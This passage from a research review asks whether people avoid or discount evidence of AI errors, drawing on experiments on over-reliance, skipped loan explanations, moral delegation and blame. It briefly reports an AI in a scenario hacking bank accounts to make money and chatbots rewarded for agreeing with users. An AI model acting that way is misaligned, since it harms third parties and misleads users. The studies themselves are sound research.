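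Image concerns can explain only the difference in avoidance between the two versions. In the study with the smallest effect, avoidance fell from 65% to 56%, so image concerns accounted for 9 of the 65 points, or 14%. In the study with the largest effect, they accounted for 34%. The smallest difference was only weakly significant, but in every study most of the ignorance remained when there was no selfish reason for it.

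Earlier researchers often used a different comparison, subtracting the share of people who chose selfishly when they could see all the payments from the share who did not look. In the studies where Exley and Kessler could make this calculation, it attributed 40% to 56% of the avoidance to image concerns, about twice the share they found with their control. The calculation wrongly counts people as excuse-seekers when they skip the information out of confusion or laziness and then take the larger payment.

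People may have ignored the information in the control version because none of their own money was at stake. To check this, the researchers ran another version in which both payments went to the person deciding. Depending on the coin flip, option A paid a total of 70 cents or $1.10, and option B paid $1.00 or 60 cents. Choosing A without looking paid 90 cents on average, while looking first and taking the better option paid $1.05. Looking was free, yet 55% of participants did not look.

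A wish to protect a belief does not easily explain that result, and rational inattention explains it only if one click felt like more than 15 cents' worth of work. Many people probably did not stop to think about whether to look. In another version of the game, with the usual payments, participants had to state whether they wanted the information before they could choose an option, and avoidance dropped from 65% to 21%.

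Attention may not explain all of that drop. Refusing openly can also feel more blameworthy than just moving on, so a person who wants an excuse not to know might look anyway. But when Larson and Capra made students choose in private between two folders, about half still picked the one that kept them ignorant. A private forced choice is therefore a better test than one in which participants feel watched.

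People may also have unselfish reasons not to look. They might dislike favouring one stranger over another, or not want to learn that an outcome they hoped for is impossible. When the researchers changed the payments so that the two strangers' interests no longer conflicted, avoidance fell from 55% to 43% in one study and from 52% to 45% in another. Both of these lower rates were still above the share that image concerns could explain in any of the studies.

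If an AI system offers an optional page about its errors and 60% of users never open it, many of them may have no feelings about its contents. An experiment that only counts unopened pages could therefore greatly exaggerate how many people want to stay ignorant.

### Relying on AI without checking

Two sets of experiments found that people rely on wrong answers from AI even when they have no obvious reason to protect the system. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong about these details.

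In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Across the experiments in which accuracy earned no money, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of those with AI must have given up correct answers of their own for the AI's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI and 29.6 without.

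In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. People with these incentives asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. Among people with AI, incentives raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7% in the last two experiments.

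The payments also suggest that people answered because they believed the AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI and incentives got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong, so they lost about 6 cents per question. They would have done better to decline every time. But their average confidence was 73.5, and if they had been right 73.5% of the time, they would have gained almost 5 cents per question. Answering was therefore reasonable given what they believed.

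Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants could not know that. Stronger models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question but the hardest, so someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably have expected decent answers. The experiments show that people can be badly miscalibrated when a system is much worse than they expect, but they do not measure how often this happens with systems that are usually correct.

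The participants were probably not trying to avoid bad news about the AI. They had not chosen the model, did not know its name, had no reason to care whether it was good at film trivia, and had no record of its errors to ignore. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, whether having an answer made it easier to commit, or whether the fluent wording kept them from noticing their doubts.

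Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, people could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

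In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

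People who trusted AI more and people who scored lower on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers more often. This fits trust and the difficulty of checking better than a wish to stay ignorant. Checking an answer meant solving the puzzle oneself, which takes effort. A thirty-second time limit did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. One might expect an increase if they were mainly saving effort, but consulting the chatbot took time too.

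Shaw and Nave also tested whether people would change their behaviour if they learned about the errors. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who had neither rewards nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything it said. Because they received both rewards and feedback, it is unclear which of them helped.

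Many of these participants used evidence of failure that they hadn't asked for, but participants still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The rewards may have been too small to make solving a puzzle worth the effort, and some people may still have trusted the chatbot after seeing it fail. Neither set of experiments measured whether participants would have declined to see the chatbot's error rate, so their remaining reliance on it is not evidence of avoidance.

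### What a convincing test would need

A test of motivated avoidance has to offer people a clear fact about an AI system they will keep using, such as its error rate on the task they are about to do. Participants should have to choose privately whether to see it, and wait equally long either way. This removes most refusals caused by haste or by not noticing the option. The fact must also be useful, so participants should earn money for accurate work and be able to check the system's answers.

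The experiment then needs two groups who would benefit equally from knowing the error rate but differ in how much it could hurt them. Suppose everyone states which of two AI systems they would rather use. A coin toss then decides whether they get their choice or a computer picks for them at random. Some people will get their preferred system because they chose it, and others by luck. Both groups use the same system for the same work, but only those who chose it have a decision to regret. If those who chose decline to see the error rate more often than those who got the system by luck, effort and lack of interest cannot easily explain the difference.

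Before the choice, each participant could see a few of the system's real past answers, selected at random, so that some would see several mistakes and others none. People who are saving effort should want to know the error rate more after seeing mistakes. If seeing mistakes makes people who chose the system less interested in the error rate, but makes people who got the system by chance more interested, avoidance becomes the best explanation. A small bonus for looking would strengthen the case, because anyone who turns it down is not merely indifferent.

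The experimenter should give another group the error rate without asking whether they want it. Comparing how much this group and the people who had a choice trust and check the system would show whether staying ignorant made any difference. At the end, the experimenter could ask everyone to estimate how often the system fails, and pay them for accuracy, to find out whether those who looked at the error rate took it in.

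Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people decline to learn the error rate in every group except those who chose their system and then saw mistakes, where 30% decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an experiment would need about 540 people in each of the four groups, or more than 2,100 in total. The group that learns the error rate without a choice would add to that total. With fifty people per group, the experiment would probably not detect the difference even if the motive were real.

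## Do people turn down information about an AI when it is offered?

No published experiment on AI seems to meet all of these conditions, but two research projects meet some of them. In both, people could request or decline an explanation of an AI system's output. More than half declined in one project, and about one in seven in the other.

### Loan officers who skip the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. Each considered two real applicants for $10,000 loans. An AI system had rated one applicant low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both. The lender would act on a participant's response if a random draw picked it.

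According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the online research library Altiorem, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar that depended on loan repayment. The repayment bonus gave people a reason to follow the AI, because they could lose the dollar by approving a risky borrower.

The explanations used a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose an AI puts the risk of default at 10% for a man with steady employment and 16% for a man with a gap in employment. For women, it gives 12% and 20%. The gap adds 6 points for men and 8 for women, so SHAP assigns it the average, 7. Being a woman adds 2 points without a gap and 4 with one, so SHAP assigns it 3. The two add up to the 10-point difference between a man with steady employment and a woman with a gap. A loan officer who reads this explanation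 learns that the AI rated the applicant a higher risk partly because she is a woman.

Chan (2025) registered a plan for a study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, with a target of 2,500 participants. One version of the explanation was to describe only vaguely how the AI worked, another would list only financial factors, and a third would also list race and gender. Some participants could choose whether to see an explanation, and some of those would first read a hint that the AI might use financial factors or that it might use demographic ones. Other participants would either always see an explanation or never see one.

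About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version of the paper. This difference alone is not evidence of avoidance, because a loan officer can use a risk score to decide which applicant to prefer, while an explanation takes longer to read and may not change the decision.

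The comparison between the two bonuses is more informative. When the experiment drew attention to fairness, people on the repayment bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to skip the explanation. They were not simply less interested in information, because they were also more likely to ask for the risk scores. The gap in skipping explanations almost disappeared when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial.

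Altiorem's summary puts the gap at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that the share of people skipping the explanation rose from about 45% to about 54%. The two summaries' figures differ slightly because they appear to describe different versions of the paper. By Altiorem's figures, the repayment bonus accounts for about 16% of the refusals among people who received it, close to the low end of what Exley and Kessler found for image concerns.

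### Did the explanation matter to them?

Explanations that revealed bias changed some decisions. When participants learned that race and gender had raised an applicant's risk score, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies that the share rose from about 18% to about 26%. The change did not seem to come from participants losing faith in the AI's accuracy, because it remained after Chan controlled for their paid estimates of how well the AI would perform.

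Those decisions help to test another possible reason for the gap between the bonuses. Someone who wants the dollar may have decided to follow the AI whatever its reasons are, in which case the AI's explanation is useless to them and skipping it saves a little reading. Someone on a fixed bonus has more use for the explanation, because they can correct an unfair recommendation without losing money. The phone numbers don't rule this out, because if there is no unfairness to correct, people on either bonus have little use for the explanation, and the gap should disappear even if nobody is avoiding anything.

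Willful ignorance explains the gap well, but indifference could also explain it. The best evidence against indifference would come from people on the repayment bonus who were shown the explanation without being given a choice. If they overrode the AI more often after learning of the bias, the information mattered to them, and others on the same bonus had a reason to avoid it. The 7.4-point change makes this plausible but doesn't show that it holds for people on the repayment bonus in particular.

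Participants also judged other loan officers and could pay a small amount to reduce those officers' bonuses. They imposed penalties equal to 13.3% of earnings on officers who stood to gain from repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendation. Avoiding the information therefore did not protect officers from other people's judgment. It may still have eased their own consciences, which is how moral wiggle room would help someone who decides in private.

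People may also avoid information about race and gender because they fear looking prejudiced. The University of Amsterdam's *bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes three experiments in which professional hiring managers chose whether to see personal information about candidates. The researchers told the managers that gender or race had unfairly affected interview scores and explained how to use the information to correct this. More than half still declined to see it. When the bias came from the time of day the interview took place, most managers looked at the information and made the correction.

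*Bias Is Not Color Blind*, the research report on those experiments, attributes the 3,621 participants' refusals to a fear of appearing biased. The managers were not using AI, and they gave up accuracy for no financial gain. Some of Chan's loan officers may have felt the same fear, including those on the fixed bonus. That fear could explain many of the refusals in both groups, but it explains the gap between them only if a financial stake makes people more afraid of looking prejudiced.

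### Undervaluing an explanation without a motive

In another experiment, Chan removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower with a two-year gap in employment had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label by stating the most they would pay. The procedure was designed to make honest bidding the best strategy.

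They then received a private note saying that the borrower had spent the two years in a professional training programme. According to *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for this experiment, the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. The note was therefore relevant only if the gap had led the AI to label this borrower high-risk, in which case the AI had probably misjudged the borrower.

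The note should therefore have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose a correct guess earns $1, and there is a 50% chance that the gap caused the label. Before the note, the borrower has a 30% chance of having repaid, whichever factor caused the label. The best guess is "defaulted", which is right 70% of the time, and the explanation is worth nothing because it can't change that guess.

Suppose that after the note, the chance of repayment is 80% if the gap was the reason for the label and still 30% if it wasn't. Someone without the explanation guesses "repaid" and is right 55% of the time, the average of the two chances. Someone with the explanation guesses "repaid" if it mentions the gap and "defaulted" if it doesn't. They are right 80% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, or 75% on average. The explanation is now worth 20 cents.

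After the note, participants were instead willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among people whom the experimenter had led through the two possibilities and what each would mean for the guess. Chan concludes that people fail to see how an explanation would combine with what they already know. Perhaps the note made participants feel that they already had all the information they needed.

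Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall in bids could reflect fading interest. Fading interest can't explain why bids rose in the group that received guidance, although the guidance may also have hinted that the explanation was worth buying. Either way, the participants had no biased recommendation to excuse and would have earned more by guessing correctly. If a bank's loan officers ignore explanations, they may not realise what the explanations are for.

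### Onlookers who almost always ask

The doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two online experiments that Hüholt ran with Jella Pfeiffer, Pascal Heßler and Hannah Seidler. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and had to either stay on course or swerve. Either choice would hit pedestrians in the moral version of the story and only damage property in the neutral version.

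Participants first said what they would do and then learned what the AI had decided. They could click to see a more detailed explanation, which did not affect their pay. Everyone had to wait a minute and a half, so declining did not save time.

Most participants clicked to see the explanation. In the first experiment, with 393 participants, 88% did so in the neutral version and 85% in the moral one. In the second, with 492 participants, the shares were 85% and 86%. The difference between versions was not statistically significant in either experiment.

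In the first experiment, people expected to feel more anxious reading the explanation in the moral version than in the property version, by 0.56 points on a four-point scale. But in the moral version, those who expected more anxiety were no less likely to ask for the explanation. More anxious people asked less often only when the accident involved property. Curiosity predicted who would ask much better than anxiety did. These results count against a simple account in which people avoid information because the subject is distressing.

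The first experiment also showed an apparent sign of avoidance. When the AI disagreed with the participant's choice, 91% asked for an explanation in the neutral version but only 77% in the moral one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it fits the idea that people don't want their moral judgement challenged. However, only 50 people disagreed with the AI in the moral version, and the difference would have disappeared if seven more of them had asked for an explanation.

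To check this, the researchers selected scenarios during the second experiment so that the AI disagreed with about half of the participants in each version. The drop did not appear again. In the moral version, 87% asked when the AI disagreed with them and 85% when it agreed. In the neutral version, 91% asked when it disagreed and 79% when it agreed. Disagreement therefore made people more likely to ask when property was at stake and had little effect when lives were at stake.

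### What defence motivation adds

The second experiment also measured defence motivation (the wish to protect one's existing judgement) and accuracy motivation (the wish to get it right). Defence motivation was higher in the moral version (4.93 on a seven-point scale) than in the neutral one (4.50). People with higher defence motivation were less likely to ask for the explanation, while those with higher accuracy motivation were much more likely to ask.

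If people refuse explanations to protect their judgement, defence motivation should matter most when the AI disagrees with them. The estimates differ in that direction. Each extra point of defence motivation multiplied the odds of asking for an explanation by about 0.45 after a disagreement and about 0.73 after an agreement. For someone with a 90% chance of asking, one more point would lower that chance to about 80% after a disagreement and 87% after an agreement.

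The difference between those two effects was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.069). The dissertation's general abstract overstates this result by describing "particularly pronounced avoidance" when the AI conflicts with a person's own judgement. The chapter's abstract more accurately calls the evidence suggestive.

An exploratory analysis gives the idea some further support. When the AI disagreed with participants, those who expected more discomfort from the explanation were less likely to ask for it (p = 0.008). The link almost disappeared when the AI agreed. But this was one of several models the researchers tried, and only about 70 of the 492 participants declined the explanation, too few for a precise estimate.

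The measures of motivation also have a weakness. One item for accuracy motivation measures whether people wanted the most accurate understanding of the situation, which is close to measuring whether they wanted an explanation. An item for defence motivation measures how much they thought about their own original decision when judging the AI's, which they could do out of simple interest. The researchers measured these motives but didn't vary them, so the results don't establish that wanting to defend one's judgement causes people to avoid explanations.

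### Why the results differ

The two projects asked a similar question in very different circumstances:

| | Loan experiment | Self-driving car experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's role | Decides which loans to approve | Watches an AI decide |
| Money at stake | Some earn $1 only after repayment | None |
| People affected | Real loan applicants | Nobody |
| Use of the explanation | Can change the decision | Cannot change anything |
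| What it may reveal | Race and gender raised the risk score | How the AI weighed up the two sides |
| Share who asked | About 45% | 85% to 88% |

The bonus can explain only a small part of the difference. It changed the share of loan officers who skipped the explanation by 9 or 10 percentage points, while the projects differ by about 40. Even on a fixed bonus, close to half of the loan officers skipped the explanation.

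Responsibility probably matters too. A loan officer who learns that the AI penalised a woman must either correct the decision or knowingly let it stand, whereas someone reading about an imaginary car has no such choice to make. Hüholt similarly argues that any avoidance in the car experiments would come from discomfort, since the explanation did not oblige anyone to act. Discomfort alone may be a weak reason to avoid an explanation.

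The loan explanations were also likely to be less welcome than the car's. Most loan officers would recognise discrimination by race or gender as wrong. The car's AI had learned from a large survey of people's moral preferences and faced a dilemma with no agreed answer, so its reasons would not necessarily expose a fault. Its explanation could even reassure participants who had made the same choice.

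Finally, people in the car experiments had an unusual incentive to click. The scenario was new to them, and they had to wait ninety seconds with nothing else to do, so they may have accepted out of boredom. An employee with forty more applications to process would have neither the novelty nor the spare time, so 85% is probably too high for ordinary work.

Because all these features changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. An experiment could separate their effects by giving Chan's loan officers the same ninety-second wait, or by paying the onlookers in the car experiment according to whether they endorsed the AI's choice. Paying them this way would test whether people with a stake in the AI being right become less curious about its reasons.

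Clicking to see information is also weak evidence that people read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out, then saw an AI's prediction, usually with an explanation. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

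The participants were not necessarily careless. In the case with the hidden instruction, all of them had already chosen the correct answer, and the AI agreed. Spillner and colleagues found that people spent 46% less time on this step when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. Accuracy also rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and people who decided quickly did no worse. Participants seem to have looked more closely when the AI disagreed with them, as in Hüholt's neutral version. People who mainly wanted to protect their first answer would have had more reason to hurry past a disagreement.

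### Offers of failure records

These studies test whether people want explanations of an AI's decisions rather than records of its failures. An explanation can describe a correct decision, while error rates can reveal serious problems without explaining any of the errors. Chan's experiment comes closer to an audit because the explanation could reveal discrimination, but it gave only the reasons for one prediction. A loan officer who read it would not learn how often the AI was wrong.

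The closest experiment on error rates tested how people choose between AI systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, had 330 people judge skin images for signs of cancer, decide on loan applications and spot fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could give their own answer or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right about 90% of the time, and the researchers set the bad ones to average 15%. Participants earned about 10 pence for each correct answer.

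In some groups, participants could see a system's accuracy score by moving the cursor over it, but a third of the bad systems displayed a high score. People used the scores to avoid bad systems and earned more as a result, except when nearly all the systems were bad. The scores did not make them delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated.

One group of 30 people also saw a second indicator that, together with the accuracy score, identified the good systems. They avoided the bad ones but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This cost them about 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. These participants relied on good systems too little, the opposite of what one would expect if they had been ignoring bad news to keep their confidence high.

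But they had little confidence in any one system to protect, because the pool changed after every round and nobody had an earlier choice to defend or a favourite tool to keep using. A low score was also useful, because a better system might be one click away. A manager who has spent a year's budget on a single system can do less with a bad score and has more reason to regret it.

An experiment on computer advice comes closer to testing regret. In *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues offered participants help from a decision support system with a difficult planning problem. Ten customer orders competed for time on a machine, each with its own quantity, revenue and cost of rejection. Participants did not avoid the advice when it might suggest changing their first solution.

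That counts against the prediction that people will refuse information that could prove them wrong, at least when the mistake is small and they can still correct it. But the advice concerned the participant's errors, not the system's, and someone can welcome a computer's help without wanting to know how often it gets things wrong.

Momsen and colleagues did find avoidance in another part of the experiment, where participants turned down information that could have tempted them to act selfishly. They may have wanted to commit themselves to a more generous choice, although the researchers also discuss other explanations. Chan's loan officers seem to have done the reverse, avoiding information that could have made it harder to keep acting in their own interest. People can therefore refuse information either to stay generous or to protect a bonus, and the number of refusals does not show which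 motive they had.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people decline to see the error rate, audit results or past wrong answers of an AI system they are committed to using.

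## How do people keep a good opinion of an AI despite evidence against it?

People who look at an AI system's failures can still think well of it. They can blame the errors on the user, dismiss them as rare or out of date, or change their minds less than the evidence warrants. This is motivated reasoning if they do it because they want to keep their good opinion. But some errors are the user's fault, are rare, or have since been fixed, so keeping a good opinion after seeing failures doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

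### Handing an AI a moral choice

Hüholt ran two experiments, with about 5,600 participants, on whether people would let an AI they knew nothing about make a moral decision for them. Participants chose between donating $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. For one in ten participants, the researchers actually made the donation.

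Instead of choosing, some participants could delegate to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Nobody learned how the AI or the other participant would decide. People who delegated avoided making the decision and never found out which charity got the money.

In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, compared with 6.75% when they could give it to a person. In the second, which had 4,843 participants from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. Earlier research had mostly found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. But many of those studies asked people to judge hypothetical cases as outsiders, whereas these participants had to make the decision themselves if they didn't delegate it.

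Participants in the first experiment explained their choice in their own words. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. Most of the extra delegation to the AI therefore came from people who said it would decide better, though they had no information to support that. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it could do little more than imitate them.

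### Is the good opinion an excuse?

Hüholt argues that people talk themselves into believing in the AI's ability because this makes delegating look sensible rather than evasive. The second experiment tested this by making the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. People have more responsibility to escape when the decision is real, so they should also have more reason to exaggerate the AI's ability. After deciding, all participants rated their agreement with three statements about AI's ability, such as "AI can make good moral decisions", from 1 to 5.

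| | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to an AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to a person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI by people who could delegate to an AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Rating of AI by people who could delegate to a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Consistent with this explanation, ratings of AI were higher when the decision was real, but only among people who could delegate it to an AI. On a five-point scale, people who delegated to an AI felt 1.0 point less responsible than those who did not delegate, and people who delegated to a person felt 0.76 points less responsible. However, people who felt little responsibility to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

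The rise in the ratings is small, at 0.18 points or 0.17 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each of the two AI groups, the one facing the real decision would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant still doubted that AI was good at moral decisions. The result shows people becoming slightly less sceptical rather than keeping a high opinion of AI despite the evidence.

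Real stakes may also have made people think harder. Someone who at first dismisses the idea of a machine making moral decisions might become more open to it after considering it seriously. The unchanged ratings in the other group do not rule this out, because people who could only delegate to a person had no reason to think about AI.

A simpler explanation, that the real decision led more people to delegate to the AI, would account for about a sixth of the difference in ratings. People who delegated to the AI rated it about 0.73 points higher, but the share who delegated rose by only 3.8 percentage points, which would raise the average rating by 0.038 × 0.73, or about 0.03 points.

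The wish to escape responsibility doesn't fully explain the AI's appeal either. The share of people who delegated was 14 percentage points higher for the AI than for a person when the decision was real, and still 5 points higher when it was hypothetical.

To test whether people believed their own ratings, researchers could ask a question with a correct answer, such as how often the AI picks the charity most people pick, and pay participants for accuracy. If people facing a real decision still overestimated the AI, they had probably persuaded themselves. If they didn't, their higher ratings were more likely justifications they didn't quite believe. Either way, the participants had seen no evidence against the AI, and ignoring a known failure may be harder than making a convenient guess about something they don't know.

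### Failing to notice errors

An AI's errors don't lower people's opinion of it if they don't notice them. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which researchers led by Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same error-filled document. The researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Reviewers who thought an AI employee had written it found fewer errors. They also felt less accountable and blamed the AI.

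These reviewers had no obvious reason to protect the AI's reputation. They may have read less carefully because they felt less responsible for the result. But the effect on their opinion could be the same, because a reviewer who misses half the errors will think the AI makes half as many as it does.

Scientific American reports an experiment in which people who expected a chatbot to be caring had a more positive experience with it. People who expect warmth write to the chatbot differently and get different replies, which may explain part of the difference. Someone with a high opinion of a chatbot may therefore see better behaviour from it than a sceptic does.

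*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a 2026 review, argues that users also steer chatbots towards the answers they want by asking leading questions and stopping once they get a fluent answer. It also notes that developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which rewards agreement. A user who asks "These figures are right, aren't they?" may therefore get a yes and count it as a check. This is a plausible account of how confidence could grow without evidence, but the review doesn't test users' motives experimentally.

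### Blaming the user

Someone who notices an error can protect their opinion of the AI by blaming the person who used it. Many users blame themselves. *My Fault, Not the Machine's* (Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray, 2025) surveyed 630 users of generative AI, and 66.4% said they were primarily at fault for errors in AI-assisted work. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 466 people that participants mainly held themselves accountable, whether the work succeeded or failed.

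People can accept the blame for an AI's mistake without having a high opinion of the AI, just as an editor can take responsibility for printing a false story and still think the reporter is careless. The users in the survey by Biswas and colleagues said they often evaluated and edited the AI's output. They may have overstated how carefully they check, but their answers suggest that they expected mistakes.

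Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested more directly whether people excuse an AI's mistakes. In four studies, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without being told clearly which member had caused it. When participants imagined themselves on the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if their partner was an AI than if it was a person.

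People seem to have excused the AI because they thought it had less freedom to act differently. A threat to the participants' self-worth did not explain the result. People can therefore excuse an AI without wanting to protect it, much as they would blame a driver rather than a satnav.

In the fourth study, participants judged either their own responsibility or someone else's. With an AI partner, they gave themselves 55.6 points and another person 64.1. With a human partner, they gave themselves 45.3 and another person 55.1. People were easier on themselves by 8 to 10 points in both cases, so working with an AI did not increase their bias in their own favor.

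Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people use AI as an excuse. In one study, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit or narrowly missed a pedestrian after its owner chose the driving style. They rated the car's ability to perceive and act for itself at 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined being the owner and 3.5 when the owner was someone else.

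In a second study, about half of the 587 participants judged either themselves or another person for keeping $8 of $10 and giving a stranger $2. Scores ran from −50 to 50, with lower scores meaning harsher judgement. When an AI adviser had rated the split ethical, participants gave themselves −11.6 and others −20.8. When it had rated the split unethical, they gave themselves −18.2 and others −12.9. People were more lenient with themselves than with others only when they could share the blame with the AI.

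This kind of excuse has a mixed effect on the AI's reputation, because the AI can share the blame only if it seems able to make decisions and has made a bad one. A driver who blames the car may end up thinking it is both clever and dangerous. All of these participants judged imagined events, and people might judge their own real mistakes differently.

An AI that acts more independently gets more of the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation, because the AI had clearly chosen the method. If that explanation is right, users of AI agents should find it harder to blame the prompt than chatbot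 users do.

People blame users even when they have no AI system to defend, so blaming the user is not in itself a sign of motivated reasoning. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants discussed several scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and in every one they put some of the blame on a human. They often thought the user should have understood the system's limits or switched to another system. Participants who didn't use AI responded this way too.

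Others blamed the developer. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. Someone who makes this distinction can be angry with a company and still trust its product. But the participants named hallucinations, in which a chatbot makes things up, as the error most likely to make them stop using it.

A user who blames an AI's error on a vague prompt can test that explanation by writing a clearer prompt and seeing whether the error disappears. They are more likely to be biased if they never try this, or if they give the AI full credit for good answers to equally vague prompts.

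### Rare failures and old ones

People can often reasonably treat a failure as an exception. If an AI system has failed once in 100 jobs and then fails on the next one, its failure rate rises only from 1% to about 2%, so a user is right to change their opinion of it only slightly.

People can overrate an AI system when they judge each failure separately. Suppose a system fails in 5 out of 100 jobs, and each time the user finds something unusual about the job, such as a badly scanned page or an odd file format. If they exclude all five, they will think the system never fails. They could avoid this by deciding in advance which jobs count, or by also excluding successes on unusual jobs.

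Old failures raise a similar problem, because developers replace their models often and a new version may not have the same fault. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge a chatbot too harshly. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the chatbot in their puzzle experiments to give wrong answers, so its error rate is poor evidence of how often any chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

The more likely it is that the developer fixed an old failure, the more a user should discount it. Suppose the old version of a system got 20% of its citations wrong. A user thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer fixed the problem and the new version gets only 2% wrong, and a 30% chance that nothing has changed. They should expect an error rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, rather than the 2% they could expect if the fix were certain.

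Checking ten citations is a quick way to test whether the developer has fixed the problem. If the user starts out 70% sure that it is fixed, finding no errors raises that to about 95%, finding one lowers it to 59%, and finding two lowers it to 11%. A user who keeps saying that the problem must be fixed by now, but never checks, may prefer not to know.

A double standard about old evidence is another warning sign. If an update makes last year's results out of date, that applies to successes as well as failures. Someone who dismisses an old audit but still quotes an equally old success story is choosing evidence by its conclusion. No experiment appears to have measured how often AI users do this.

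### Do people react less to bad news?

People who accept that an unfavorable figure is accurate may still not adjust their expectations enough. The best-known evidence comes from Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. They asked 19 people to estimate their chances of 80 bad events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how common the event was among people like them, and they later estimated all the chances again.

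People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. For each percentage point between their first estimate and the true average, they moved about 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad news. They remembered both kinds of figures equally well, so forgetting the bad news does not explain the difference.

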